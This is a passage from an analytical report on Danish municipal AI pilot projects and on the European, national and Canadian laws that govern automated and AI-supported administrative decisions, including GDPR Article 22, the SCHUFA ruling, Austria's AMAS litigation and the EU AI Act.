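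An invented example shows how quickly certainty runs out. Suppose the software finds 40 earlier jobseekers who resemble a 45-year-old welder. Twelve of them took a driving course, and eight of those found work (67%). Of the 28 who didn't take it, 17 found work (61%). The course appears to add six percentage points, but the usual margin of error on that difference is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.67\times 0.33}{12}+\frac{0.61\times 0.39}{28}}\approx 0.32$$

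or 32 points in either direction. The course might help a great deal, or it might do harm. Odense could widen the group to get more people, but then they would resemble the welder less.

Three caseworkers got thorough technical training, gave advice during development and spoke for their colleagues in the pilot, so poor preparation with staff doesn't explain this failure. The caseworkers helped to design an interface that users liked from the start, but the recommendations it showed were weak.

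**Job matching.** Copenhagen and Syddjurs, a municipality in eastern Jutland, set out to match jobseekers' CVs with vacancies and to suggest work in fields the jobseekers had not considered. The project ended in April 2021 with a white paper, Københavns Kommune og Syddjurs Kommune's *Signaturprojekt om Bedre match mellem ledige borgere og virksomheder* (2021). It presents three clickable mock-ups, for matching, for an overview of the labour market and for help with CVs. The project team tested the mock-ups with jobseekers and staff but wrote no working software.

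The white paper says that coding a solution was never the goal, but the project overview says that the original purpose was to develop an algorithm and that the team dropped this for several reasons. Either way, the municipalities spent a year working out what a tool would need and never found out whether one would match people well.

The team noticed that a good match often depends on what staff tell each other in conversation, such as what a particular employer is like to work for. They ruled out new data and decided that a tool must not depend on such unrecorded knowledge. This made the designs easier to build but left out some of what an experienced job consultant uses. Caseworkers in Gladsaxe likewise kept their most useful categories out of the files.

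Syddjurs also led a project to find delays in employment casework and predict which jobseekers' cases would go badly. It used process mining, which reconstructs how cases move through an office from the times at which staff record each step. The project team dropped the prediction because of the legal finding. Poor records hampered the rest of the work. Much of the relevant information was in free text, and the timestamps were unreliable because staff had not recorded every action separately.

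### Requests for home cleaning

Older or disabled people in Denmark can ask their municipality for help with cleaning. Esbjerg wanted software to open a case automatically when someone asked, send the person the required information about data use, and separate simple requests from complicated ones that needed special attention.

The project never got past a prototype. The records were worse than the team had expected, and caseworkers had decided similar requests in different ways, so there was no single practice for a model to learn. The team also had not settled whether it could lawfully automate part of an individual assessment.

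Even software that sorts cases without deciding them can lead caseworkers to miss important facts. If a woman mentions only that she can't manage the vacuum cleaner, and the software classifies her request as simple, nobody may ask why. The reason might be a recent fall or the first signs of dementia, which could make the case complicated but might emerge only if a caseworker already treated it that way.

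### Six projects in daily use

The 2024 evaluation rests mainly on the projects' own accounts: their reports, a questionnaire from that spring, and a group interview with four municipalities. It found six finished projects in operation. One was Copenhagen's set of robots. The others were:

- Norddjurs's software for sorting incoming mail, which handles about 80% of the distribution and runs in seven municipalities.
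- Roskilde's telephone assistant, Kommune Kiri, which answers some 800 different questions and saves about 500 calls a month.
- FleetOptimiser, from Syddjurs, which works out how many cars and bicycles a municipality needs. Aarhus used it to remove 13 cars from its home-care fleet.
- Sønderborg's tool for finding passages that staff may have to withhold when someone requests access to documents.
- Sønderborg's RefCase, which supports decisions on aids that people wear on the body.

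All six reported greater efficiency, but only Copenhagen gave the number of posts saved. The other savings may be small. If each of Kiri's 500 calls would have taken five minutes, the assistant saves about 42 hours a month, or a third of one post.

According to the evaluation, 22 of the 40 projects were in operation or had the potential to be. That figure seems to be the sum of six projects in operation, five that continued under other arrangements and 11 that were unfinished. If so, a project could count as having potential only because it was unfinished.

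The evaluation gives three different figures for the number of unfinished projects, 11, 15 and 18. The figure of 15 may leave out three continuing projects that had already reported savings, which would explain the 18, and the evaluation's project-by-project list also supports 18. The safest summary is that six projects were in operation, 16 had ended without going into operation and 18 were still running. Three of the 16 had continued as part of another signature project.

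Digitaliseringsstyrelsen concludes from the six that AI succeeded where the legal issues were simpler, and where the software did not support a judgement or decision that affected a citizen's rights or safety. Sorting mail and counting cars fit this description well, but RefCase does not, because it supports decisions about which aid someone should get, and these affect the person's rights. It searches health information for relevant diagnoses and finds similar earlier cases so that a caseworker can decide more quickly.

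RefCase may have survived because it does so little. It gives the caseworker a clearer view of the file and an example to compare with, but doesn't predict what will happen to the applicant. One exception among six doesn't refute the general pattern, especially since the employment projects all failed, but it suggests that an authority can sometimes use AI in decisions about rights if the tool only retrieves information.

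### Predicting a case or predicting a person

Laage-Thomsen and Ratner used access requests to collect 239 documents from the projects, and classified the 37 projects that were far enough along. They classified them by whether the software supports a decision or automates a step, whether it reacts to incoming cases or continuously monitors a whole group, and what the model makes predictions about.

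| What the model predicts | Support for incoming cases | Support through monitoring | Automated step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The type or seriousness of a case | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| A person's condition or future | 6 | 11 | 0 |
| The needs of an organisation | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Most of the projects, 31 of 37, provided decision support. The six "automated" ones were far from fully automated. They mainly handled steps such as forwarding an email to the right department, where staff can still correct a mistake.

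By the summer of 2023, most of the finished support tools for incoming cases that predicted something about a person had stopped, while those that classified a case had reached at least a test in practice. Laage-Thomsen and Ratner explain that a prediction about a person usually combines data from several systems and often concerns the core of a caseworker's judgement. A model that classifies a case may need only one email or X-ray. The fund also seems to have moved away from predictions about people. After its first round in 2020, it supported only one more tool that predicted something about individuals to inform decisions on incoming cases.

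There were few projects, and many of the tools that made predictions about people were used in employment or social care, where records are poor and practice varies. This makes it hard to separate the effect of making predictions about people from the effect of working in those fields.

The typology also doesn't show how much a classification matters. Aarhus tested a model that read incoming reports of concern, such as a teacher's worry about a child, and picked out those needing urgent action. In the typology this is document classification, but an error could have delayed urgent help for a child.

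### Data, law, value and integration

For four of the 16 projects that ended unused, the main reason given was the law. For another four, it was that the software didn't perform well enough to be worth using, and for the rest it was resources, data or organisation. In the questionnaire, 79% of respondents reported problems with data and 68% reported legal problems, so most projects must have had several difficulties at once.

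Having many old cases helps only if they reflect the decisions an authority would make today. Rødovre, which worked with Aalborg on a tool for assigning rehabilitation, had cases from 2019 to 2022, but its practice had changed in the meantime. A caseworker reviewed and reclassified 432 old cases, and the team removed another 690. Employment services are especially likely to have this problem because their rules change often. Refusals can also be scarce. If 95% of applications succeed, 1,000 cases contain only 50 refusals, spread across the different reasons for refusing.

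Køge, south of Copenhagen, built a model to predict which people in home care were likely to be admitted to hospital within 30 days, which could have allowed a nurse to visit them early. The model predicted about half of the admissions, and about 80% of its warnings were correct. Køge ended the project because it couldn't find a clear enough legal basis for profiling people in home care.

Some teams chose a problem that hardly needed solving. Aarhus admitted that it had ended up trying to streamline a practice that already ran well. Roskilde found that its first idea was irrelevant to the people who would use it, changed course, and got Kommune Kiri into operation. More than half of the authorities had not involved professional staff when they first defined the task, the stage at which discovering such a mistake wastes the least work.

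Sønderborg offered staff its document-access tool for free, with training, but struggled to get them to use it. The tool didn't connect well with their case system, and some staff distrusted the language model behind it. The municipality commissioned an anthropological study to investigate. Aalborg put a rehabilitation model on hold. The official reason was that it lacked the infrastructure to run the model live, but municipalities also disagreed about whether they had the legal basis for it.

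These problems can cause one another. In the Aarhus project on reports of concern, the team avoided combining data from several systems because of the rules on profiling. The model therefore had less information than the caseworkers, performed poorly and added too little value. The evaluation classes this as a performance failure, although it began with a legal constraint. Caseworkers had also varied in how they judged earlier reports, which made the model's task harder, so it might have performed poorly even with better access to data.

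Current language models would ease some of these difficulties. They can read free text, and they can recognise a missing drawing in a building application without needing thousands of local examples. They still can't recover information that was never recorded, and authorities would still have to establish whether they may use the data.

### The 2022 finding on job-centre profiling

A decision about a different tool, Asta, stopped the profiling projects. Several municipalities were using Asta to estimate a newly unemployed person's risk of long-term unemployment. In May 2022, after a question from a political party, the national labour market agency asked the data protection authority whether municipalities had a legal basis for using it.

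Datatilsynet's *Udtalelse vedrørende kommuners hjemmel* (2022) bases its answer on Article 6(1)(e) of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which lets authorities process personal data for tasks in the public interest or in the exercise of official authority. Authorities can rely on it only if national law gives them the task, and the more intrusive the processing, the clearer that law has to be. Profiling a jobseeker is intrusive, and Danish employment law contained no provision specific enough to support it.

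*Svar på spørgsmål fra Lisbeth Bech-Nielsen (SF)* records a question in which a member of parliament said Asta was closed because it lacked a legal basis, since jobseekers' consent could not count as voluntary. That is the questioner's wording, but the reasoning is easy to follow. Someone who needs the job centre's approval to keep receiving benefit can't easily refuse its request to analyse their data.

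The finding concerned whether the use of Asta was permitted, so it did not depend on how accurately Asta predicted. By then, the labour market agency had closed the statistical part of its own national profiling tool, partly because caseworkers mostly relied on a form that jobseekers filled in before their first meeting. Both the usefulness and the legality of the statistical part had been hard to show.

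Datatilsynet clarified the position in a later decision about Copenhagen's model for identifying residents who might need training or rehabilitation. It concluded that the social services act gave the city a sufficient basis to develop and train the model, but not to use it. Some signature projects had relied on a similar exception for research, which also didn't cover operation. A municipality could therefore spend two years lawfully building a model that it could not lawfully use. Teams that looked for a legal basis only for development discovered this after they had spent the money.

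### What the new employment law changes

Denmark has now provided the missing legal basis for employment services. Parliament amended the law in December 2025, and the employment ministry used its new power to issue an order, *Bekendtgørelse om kommunernes behandling af personoplysninger med kunstig intelligens*. It allows municipalities to use AI or similar digital tools to combine and otherwise process personal data when the purpose is to support employment casework. KL's *Ny AI-hjemmel til kommunernes behandling af personoplysninger i beskæftigelsesindsatsen* gives 1 February 2026 as the starting date and presents the change as a secure framework in which each municipality can choose its own tools.

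The order addresses the 2022 objection quite directly, since that objection was mainly about combining data on a jobseeker. But it would not have saved most of the employment projects.

| Project | Main obstacle | Would the order have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Support for sanctions | A rule in place of individual judgement | Probably not |
| Predicting short unemployment | No specific legal basis, and the job centre lost the task | Only with the legal basis |
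| Recommending measures | Weak statistics and little value | Perhaps a little, by allowing more data |
| Job matching | Never went beyond mock-ups | Hard to tell |
| Finding bottlenecks | Free text and poor timestamps | Only with the prediction it dropped |

A municipality that wanted to revive Odense's tool would now have a clearer legal basis, but it would still need to know whether a driving course helps a welder find work. Legal certainty could even make it easier to buy a weak tool, because legal doubts no longer stop projects as they used to.

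The change also applies only to employment. Küçüksu and Olsen argue that Denmark has no general legal framework for public-sector AI that uses personal data, only separate provisions for particular purposes. They link this uncertainty to a "digital graveyard" of AI systems. Køge's model, for instance, was for home care, so the employment order would not cover it. A draft amendment to the elder care act would let the minister make rules on AI in that field too.

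Legislating field by field is slow, but it lets parliament set different rules for different uses, an advantage that is easily overlooked in the search for one general provision. Predicting that someone may need a nurse's visit raises different questions from predicting that someone doesn't deserve a benefit. According to the evaluation, authorities wanted this kind of clarity, including about uses that the law should not allow.

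### From prediction to drafting

Another Danish law, from 2025, deals with AI-drafted decisions at the Working Environment Authority, which inspects workplaces. The signature projects hardly touched on drafting, because none of them used generative AI. A draft decision gives an inspector findings of fact, legal reasons and a proposed outcome to consider, rather than the single number of a risk score. Nevada's trial of AI-drafted unemployment rulings is a closer guide than the signature projects to what might go wrong.

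Denmark now aims to use AI to free work equal to 30,000 full-time public posts by 2035, and a national task force is working to spread the technology. Copenhagen reports that its building robots, one of the signature projects, freed five posts. If all 98 municipalities matched that, they would free 490 posts, less than 2% of the target, and most have far fewer building cases than Copenhagen. Language models can handle many more tasks than those robots could, so the target isn't necessarily out of reach. But the trials produced few measured savings of any kind, and according to the evaluation, automating one step can push work on to someone else. For example, a tool that flags more people for help creates more visits for nurses.

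The Parliamentary Ombudsman, who checks whether Danish authorities follow the law and good administrative practice, began an inquiry into authorities' use of AI in August 2026. Nearly everything known about the forty projects comes from the organisations that ran them, so an outside investigation could provide independent evidence. If the inquiry covers individual cases, the Ombudsman could compare the reasons given in a decision with what the software had shown the caseworker. With a tool like RefCase, the Ombudsman might learn from the files whether staff explain why an aid suits the applicant or repeat the explanation from someone else's case.

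## Laws that keep the decision with an official

Several overlapping laws govern who decides a planning application or a jobseeker's case, but each has gaps and none on its own requires an official to decide. Administrative law controls who may use a public power and how. The GDPR restricts decisions that software makes without real human involvement. The EU's AI Act regulates some of the tools, and national statutes allow or forbid full automation in particular fields.

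### Duties older than computers

An authority can delegate a power only to those the law allows. Section 101 of England's Local Government Act 1972 lets a council act through a committee, an officer or another council. Software isn't on that list. Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 does allow a computer to make benefit decisions, if an official is responsible for operating it. If a council let PlanAssist grant planning permission by itself, a neighbour could argue that nobody with the power to decide had made the decision.

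Requiring an official to decide can also hurt the person who relies on the machine, as an Australian case shows. A taxpayer called Pintarich received a letter that seemed to accept a lump sum in settlement of his tax debt. Software had produced the letter from details an official typed into a template. The tax office later asked for more interest. In 2018 a federal appeal court held by two to one that the office had never decided to waive the interest, because no official had gone through the mental process of deciding.

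An authority must also consider the individual case, and it "fetters" its discretion if it treats its own rule as binding. The leading English case is *British Oxygen* (1970). A ministry gave grants for new equipment but refused them for any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The House of Lords upheld the refusal, holding that a ministry with many similar applications could adopt a policy so precise that it looked like a rule, as long as it was still willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

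A profiling threshold is much like the £25 limit. A caseworker may start from it, but must be free to depart from it for a jobseeker whose circumstances the model can't take into account. Sweden's first profiling system came close to fettering caseworkers' discretion, because they had to contact a special working group to override a "no". In Denmark, Frederiksberg's sanctions tool raised a problem under the equivalent Danish rule.

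Officials must consider everything relevant and ignore everything irrelevant, and a recommendation can lead them to break this duty without noticing. If a draft officer report gives weight to a neighbour's fear that his house will lose value, which is legally irrelevant, an officer who adopts the draft repeats the mistake. The officer can read the argument in a written draft, but a score such as 31% doesn't show which factors went into it.

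The people affected must have a chance to put their side. This is of little use to a jobseeker unless she knows about the score and can challenge it before the caseworker settles on a plan. Germany's administrative procedure act, however, lets authorities skip the hearing, and sometimes leave out the reasons, when they issue decisions with the help of automatic equipment. Those exceptions made sense for bulk notices calculated from a formula, but they are poorly suited to software that assesses people.

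Where German authorities do have to give reasons for a discretionary decision, the reasons should show the considerations behind the official's choice. A language model can easily write such a passage, but an official who signs a fluent draft may never have formed a reason of their own. Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco (2025), in *Automated Decisions in Public Administration Processes*, also count transparency and procedural fairness among the main risks of the Austrian profiling model.

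All these duties are hard to enforce in practice. Someone usually has to challenge the decision, and a file that contains a good draft and a signature gives them little evidence of a breach.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The EU's Court of Justice treats this as a ban that applies even if nobody complains.

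**There must be a decision.** The GDPR doesn't define "decision", but its preamble includes "measures" that evaluate someone's personal circumstances and gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The CJEU therefore reads the term broadly.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, which includes profiling. The GDPR defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance by predicting their work performance, health or economic situation. AMAS, the Austrian employment service's profiling model, clearly does this. Checking a dormer against a design policy isn't profiling, because it doesn't evaluate a person. But Article 22 can apply to automated processing without profiling, so it could still cover a planning system that issued refusals to named applicants.

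**The effect must be serious enough.** A benefit cut and a refusal of planning permission both have legal effects. Being kept out of a training course for a year might also meet the standard, but waiting a few extra days to see a caseworker probably doesn't.

The ban does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has given explicit consent, or EU or national law authorises it. Public authorities mostly have to rely on legal authorisation.

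A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards. According to the CJEU, these include sound statistical methods, measures to correct errors and prevent discrimination, and at least the right to have a person step in, to state one's view and to contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health information, which many employment services use. The processing also needs an ordinary legal basis under Article 6.

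People subject to such decisions can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In a 2025 case about a refused mobile phone contract, the CJEU held that a company can't meet this requirement by handing over a formula. It has to explain clearly how it used the person's data, for example by showing how different data would have changed the result. The Swedish letter that listed "city of residence" as a factor, without indicating which way it counted, would probably not meet that standard.

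### When a score is already a decision

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, made it much harder to argue that Article 22 does not concern decision support because an official always has the last word. Until then, an authority could plausibly make that argument.

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that estimates how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender turned down an applicant, known as OQ, after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. OQ asked how the agency had calculated it. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

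The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It was worried about a loophole if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, because SCHUFA would then have no duty to explain the score. The lender would have to explain it if the refusal fell under Article 22, but usually wouldn't know how the score was made. OQ then couldn't get an explanation from either of them.

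The ruling depends heavily on the facts that the German court supplied. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the CJEU relied on that court's description, in which an insufficient score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judgment gives no percentage at which a recommendation becomes a decision. It also leaves open what happens if officials nearly always follow a bad score but often disregard a good one. The reasoning would seem to make the score a decision at least for people with bad scores.

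Whether it covers drafted text is also unclear. The CJEU ruled on a probability value concerning a person, which differs from a report recommending frosted glass for a bathroom window. But its broad reading of "decision" could cover a draft refusal of benefit that the caseworker almost always signs. NEGZ's *KI in der Verwaltung* (2025), a set of slides on AI in German administration, ranks uses by their sensitivity for fundamental rights and lists complete draft decisions and complete assessments of discretion alongside fully automated decisions. This ranking is sensible because a complete draft leaves an official less to work out than a score does.

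### The Austrian litigation

Austria's courts have applied these rules to jobseekers in more detail than any other country's courts. The dispute began in August 2020, when the data protection authority banned AMAS with effect from January 2021, when all advisers would have had to start using it. The authority found that the employment service's statute described the service's general aims but didn't authorise profiling. It also considered AMAS an automated decision, because it thought the internal guidelines that left the final decision to advisers weren't binding and that some advisers might rely on the score alone.

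The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban in December 2020. It held that Article 22 covers only decisions made without any human intervention. The authority had argued that advisers with shorter appointments would routinely accept the score. The court replied that whether the service would follow its own rules was a separate question from whether AMAS was lawful.

The authority appealed to Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, which waited for the SCHUFA judgment and ruled two weeks later. In *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), the court agreed with the employment service about the ordinary legal basis. The statute listed the data that the service could process and tied them to its task of getting people into work, and the GDPR didn't require the statute to describe the profiling as well. Denmark's data protection authority had reached the opposite conclusion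 about Asta, a similar tool, in 2022.

The court ruled against the service on Article 22. It compared the adviser to the lender in the SCHUFA case and held that leaving the final decision to an adviser does not by itself take a score outside the ban. Training and guidelines might show that advisers didn't rely *exclusively* on AMAS, but the score could still mainly determine a jobseeker's group. The lower court had not established what else advisers considered or how much weight they gave it, so the Verwaltungsgerichtshof sent the case back. It added that the employment service's statute contained no provision that would permit AMAS as an automated decision. The outcome then depended on how advisers were meant to use the score.

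The Verwaltungsgerichtshof's ruling extends SCHUFA slightly. The CJEU was concerned about a gap between the organisation that calculates a score and the one that uses it. The Austrian service calculated the score and also employed the advisers, so a jobseeker could ask it about either, but the Verwaltungsgerichtshof still applied the test. The ruling therefore matters to any authority that builds its own tool.

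In the latest judgment, on 1 September 2025, the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for the employment service. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* gives the fullest account of the court's reasons. Advisers always interviewed jobseekers before assessing their chances. They could see an explanation of the classification, ask a designated colleague to check whether it was plausible, and change it, and the system could not overwrite the change. Their training covered things AMAS left out, such as motivation, debt and housing. AMAS also recorded education in only three levels, so advisers had to take account of anything more specific.

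The service also monitored how often advisers changed the result, so that it could intervene if they routinely accepted the score. Each office had an ombudsman for complaints. The court called the advisers' role "not merely formal, but rather substantive in nature" and found no sign that they would treat the score as decisive despite their instructions.

That conclusion relies more on the system's design than on its use. AMAS had run only as a voluntary pilot, and the planned mandatory use never began. The court could examine what the service told advisers to do, but it had no evidence of how thousands of advisers would use the system with ten minutes for each client. The data protection authority had cited expert reports that people tend to adopt algorithmic recommendations, but the court considered the safeguards sufficient to prevent this.

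Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) notes that the court did not permit an ordinary appeal, although the authority could still try an extraordinary one. Eurofound also describes the ruling as supporting AMAS's continued use, but according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, the service had to delete the data and the development work in autumn 2020, losing most of the roughly 2.5 million euros invested. Its head, Johannes Kopf, said the service would not revive the project and that today one would probably use AI instead of regression calculations.

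### What counts as meaningful human involvement

The usual definition of meaningful human oversight comes from guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018. Oversight must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Reviewers therefore also need enough time, though the definition doesn't mention it, because nobody can consider all the relevant data in a forty-page file in two minutes.

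This test concerns the reviewer, while SCHUFA concerns how much influence the score has, and the two can lead to different conclusions. As with unedited PlanAssist drafts, how often advisers override the score can't answer either question.

To decide whether advisers "draw strongly" on a score, a court would need to compare how often they agree with the model when they see the score and when they don't. Suppose advisers classify 100 jobseekers without seeing the score and put 70 in the same group as the model. They then classify 100 similar jobseekers with the score in front of them, and 96 match. They overrode the model four times, but the score seems to have changed about 26 results. If 94 had matched without the score, the same four overrides would mean that the score had changed almost nothing.

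The Austrian safeguards are still a useful checklist, and some would be easy to copy. An interview before the assessment lets the adviser form a view of the person that doesn't come from the model. Monitoring can at least identify advisers who haven't changed a result in two years. A court can't determine from a training manual whether reviewers catch mistakes, because that is an empirical question.

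### The EU AI Act

Article 22 mostly concerns decisions made without an official. The AI Act also covers decision support, since it regulates an AI system by what its developer intends it to do. The strictest duties short of a ban apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists most of the high-risk uses relevant to public administration.

The list includes AI that public authorities use to assess whether people are eligible for essential public assistance benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A tool that helps a caseworker decide whether to cut someone's benefit for missing a meeting is therefore on the list. Profiling scores are a less certain case. The Act's preamble mentions social services for people who have lost their jobs, so the list probably covers a score that helps determine who gets a place on a coaching programme, but it might not cover one that only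 determines who sees a caseworker first. The separate heading for employment concerns recruitment and the management of workers, though it could cover a tool that filters jobseekers for an employer's vacancy.

Planning permission isn't on the Act's high-risk list. The heading on the administration of justice covers courts, not councils. A council in Ireland or Denmark could use a copy of PlanAssist to recommend refusals without any of the high-risk duties, and the Act doesn't apply to English councils using it for English applications. The omission is understandable, because the list gives priority to systems that can affect someone's livelihood, liberty or safety, but it means that a tool that assesses a question of judgement about a neighbour's privacy is subject to lighter rules than one that produces a simple score for a coaching place.

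A use on the list can be exempt from the high-risk rules if the system poses no significant risk and doesn't materially influence the outcome. The Act allows this for narrow procedural tasks, for improving work a person has already finished, for spotting departures from earlier decision patterns, and for preparatory tasks. Indexing a claimant's file or translating a letter should qualify. The provider has to document why it thinks the exemption applies.

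A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, however modest its role, so the developer of a system that scores jobseekers can't claim it is merely preparatory. Summaries are harder to classify. A language model that lists the dates of a jobseeker's missed meetings retrieves facts. If it adds that she "shows a pattern of low commitment", it has evaluated her behaviour from personal data, which looks very much like profiling. The same product could do either, depending on the instructions an authority gives it.

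The AI Act mostly doesn't cover ordinary coded rules, because its definition of AI excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. A program that cuts someone's benefit after two missed meetings may therefore fall outside the Act but still breach Article 22 of the GDPR.

The developer of a high-risk system must design it so that the people assigned to oversee it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. The authority must choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, and tell people that it is in use. Someone harmed by a decision based on the output can ask for an explanation of the system's role even if an official made the decision, which fills much of the gap left by Article 22.

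None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI delayed them. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, the EU published the amendments on 24 July and they took effect on 27 July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new starting date for the Annex III uses, including employment and essential services.

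Tools already in use when the EU AI Act's high-risk rules take effect may have longer to comply. As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these rules to existing systems only after a significant change in their design, but it set a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. An employment service that starts using a scoring tool in 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design could go almost three years without the new duties, although the GDPR would apply throughout.

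Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments also extend the legal grounds for using personal data to detect bias. This may help more than it sounds, because checking whether a score underrates disabled jobseekers requires knowing who is disabled.

### Germany, Finland and Sweden

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act rules out full automation of discretionary decisions. It doesn't regulate drafts or recommendations, so it doesn't apply when an official signs one.

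German building law gives officials less freedom than English planning law does. An owner is entitled to a building permit if the project breaks no public-law rule. The decision on a home extension that fits a detailed local plan can therefore be close to rule-bound, and a state could in principle pass a law to automate it. An owner who wants an exemption from the plan needs a discretionary decision, which section 35a reserves for an official.

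Section 35a doesn't govern most benefit decisions either. These come under section 31a of the tenth book of the social code, which allows full automation if nothing about the individual case calls for an official to handle it. Section 31a doesn't expressly bar automating discretionary decisions, but it leaves it to the authority to decide when a case needs an official, and a jobseeker who gives a reason for missing a meeting has surely given the authority grounds to have one look at the case.

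Finland added a chapter on automated decisions to its Administrative Procedure Act in 2023. An authority may automate a case only if nothing in it needs individual assessment, or if an official has already made that assessment. The software must follow processing rules that people have drawn up in advance, which excludes models that learn their own rules from old cases. Anyone who disagrees with a decision must generally be able to have a person review it for free. Under these rules, an official can decide, for example, that a jobseeker had no valid excuse, and software can then calculate the reduction in benefit and send the letter.

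Sweden's rule is brief and much more permissive. Section 28 of its Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2018, provides that an official can make a decision alone, several can make it together, or it can be made automatically. The section doesn't exclude discretionary decisions. Municipalities initially couldn't automate decisions under it because the Local Government Act didn't let their committees delegate to software, but a 2022 amendment allowed this for most decisions.

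Section 28 contains no safeguards of its own, so Sweden has to rely on the general rights to be heard, to receive reasons and to appeal. It is debatable whether these rights are enough for Article 22's exception. Swedish caution about discretionary cases therefore comes mainly from authorities' other duties, which are hard to fulfil with software.

### Canada's impact levels

Canada bases its rules on a system's impact level rather than on whether a decision involves discretion. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a binding 2019 policy for federal departments, requires a department to fill in a questionnaire that determines this level before using a system that makes or supports administrative decisions.

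| Level | Expected effect | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little, brief and easily reversed | Software may |
| II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | Software may |
| III | High, lasting and hard to reverse | A person |
| IV | Very high, permanent and irreversible | A person |

The directive's advantage is that its rules become stricter as the harm grows. A test of discretion doesn't account for harm, though even an entirely rule-bound decision can ruin someone who receives it by mistake. The disadvantage is that the department assesses its own system. A benefit sanction might look short-term to an official who knows that the person can appeal, but not to someone who can't pay this month's rent. The directive also doesn't bind provinces or municipalities, so it wouldn't cover a permit for a home extension.

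### The United Kingdom's new rules

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22, which covers automated decisions, with Articles 22A to 22D. These have been in force since February 2026. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. The Act puts into statute a test that EU regulators had left to guidelines, but it doesn't define "meaningful".

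Previously, a public authority usually needed specific legal authorisation to make a significant decision by software alone. Now it may generally do so if it has an ordinary lawful basis for using the data and provides safeguards. It must tell the person about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and offer human intervention. The stricter rule still applies to decisions that use sensitive data such as health information, so it would cover a sanction based on medical records.

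Data protection law therefore no longer does much to keep the planning officer involved in an English loft conversion case. The obstacles to full automation are the Local Government Act, which refers to committees and officers, and the housing ministry's promise. Ministers can also make regulations specifying when human involvement counts as meaningful. In theory, a regulation could treat an officer's involvement as meaningful if they approve a batch of routine cases after looking at a sample. That would make "near instant" decisions easier to reconcile with data protection law, but it wouldn't by itself change who has the power to grant planning permission.

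### Proposals to loosen the rules

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22. The new version would state when solely automated decisions are allowed, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) criticised the proposal for moving away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The proposed conditions were largely the same as the existing exceptions. The main practical change would have been to contracts, where a company could have automated a decision even if a person could have made it. Authorities would still have needed a law authorising such decisions, with safeguards.

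The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, seems to have rejected even this change. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the Council's first compromise appeared to drop the changes to Article 22. The Council settled its position on 21 October 2026, and neither Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) nor Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* lists changes to Article 22 among the amendments the Council supports. Talks will start once the European Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The talks could revive the change, but Article 22 is unchanged for now.

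An Austrian government bill to amend the general administrative procedure act would allow authorities to issue fully automated decisions without requiring a person to make the final decision, according to the digital rights group epicenter.works (2026). Austria's chamber of commerce describes the plan as AI-supported decisions in simple, standardised mass procedures, but epicenter.works says the bill does not limit automation to such procedures.

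If they are right, Austria would have a general permission like Sweden's, only a few years after its data protection authority stopped a score that advisers were free to override. The bill would also need safeguards that satisfy Article 22, and the existing duties to hear people and consider their cases would still apply. Limiting the bill to rule-bound decisions would barely restrict the government if it really intends to cover only simple mass procedures.

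### Three cases under these rules

The table applies the rules to a discretionary decision on a home extension, a score that sorts jobseekers for help, and a benefit cut for a missed meeting. Some entries are judgements about questions that no court has settled.

| Rule | Home extension | Jobseeker's score | Benefit sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative-law duties | The officer weighs the merits and considers objections | The caseworker must be free to depart from it | Someone must consider the jobseeker's excuse |
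| GDPR Article 22 | Covers an automatic refusal; a draft report is uncertain | The score is a decision if caseworkers draw strongly on it | Software alone needs a law with safeguards |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Not listed | Probably high-risk, with no exemption because it profiles | High-risk unless the tool's role is minor and it doesn't profile |
| Germany | An official decides on exemptions from the plan | Section 35a doesn't cover a score that only advises | Full automation possible if nothing calls for an official |
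| Finland | An official must assess the merits | A learned score can't replace individual assessment | An official assesses the excuse; software can do the rest |
| Sweden | No general bar on automating discretion | No general bar, but Article 22 applies | No general bar, but Article 22 applies |
| Canada | Outside the federal directive | Depends on the impact level, if federal | A person decides at levels III and IV, if federal |
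| United Kingdom | Council powers go to committees and officers | Allowed with safeguards; stricter for health data | A computer may decide, with safeguards; stricter for health data |

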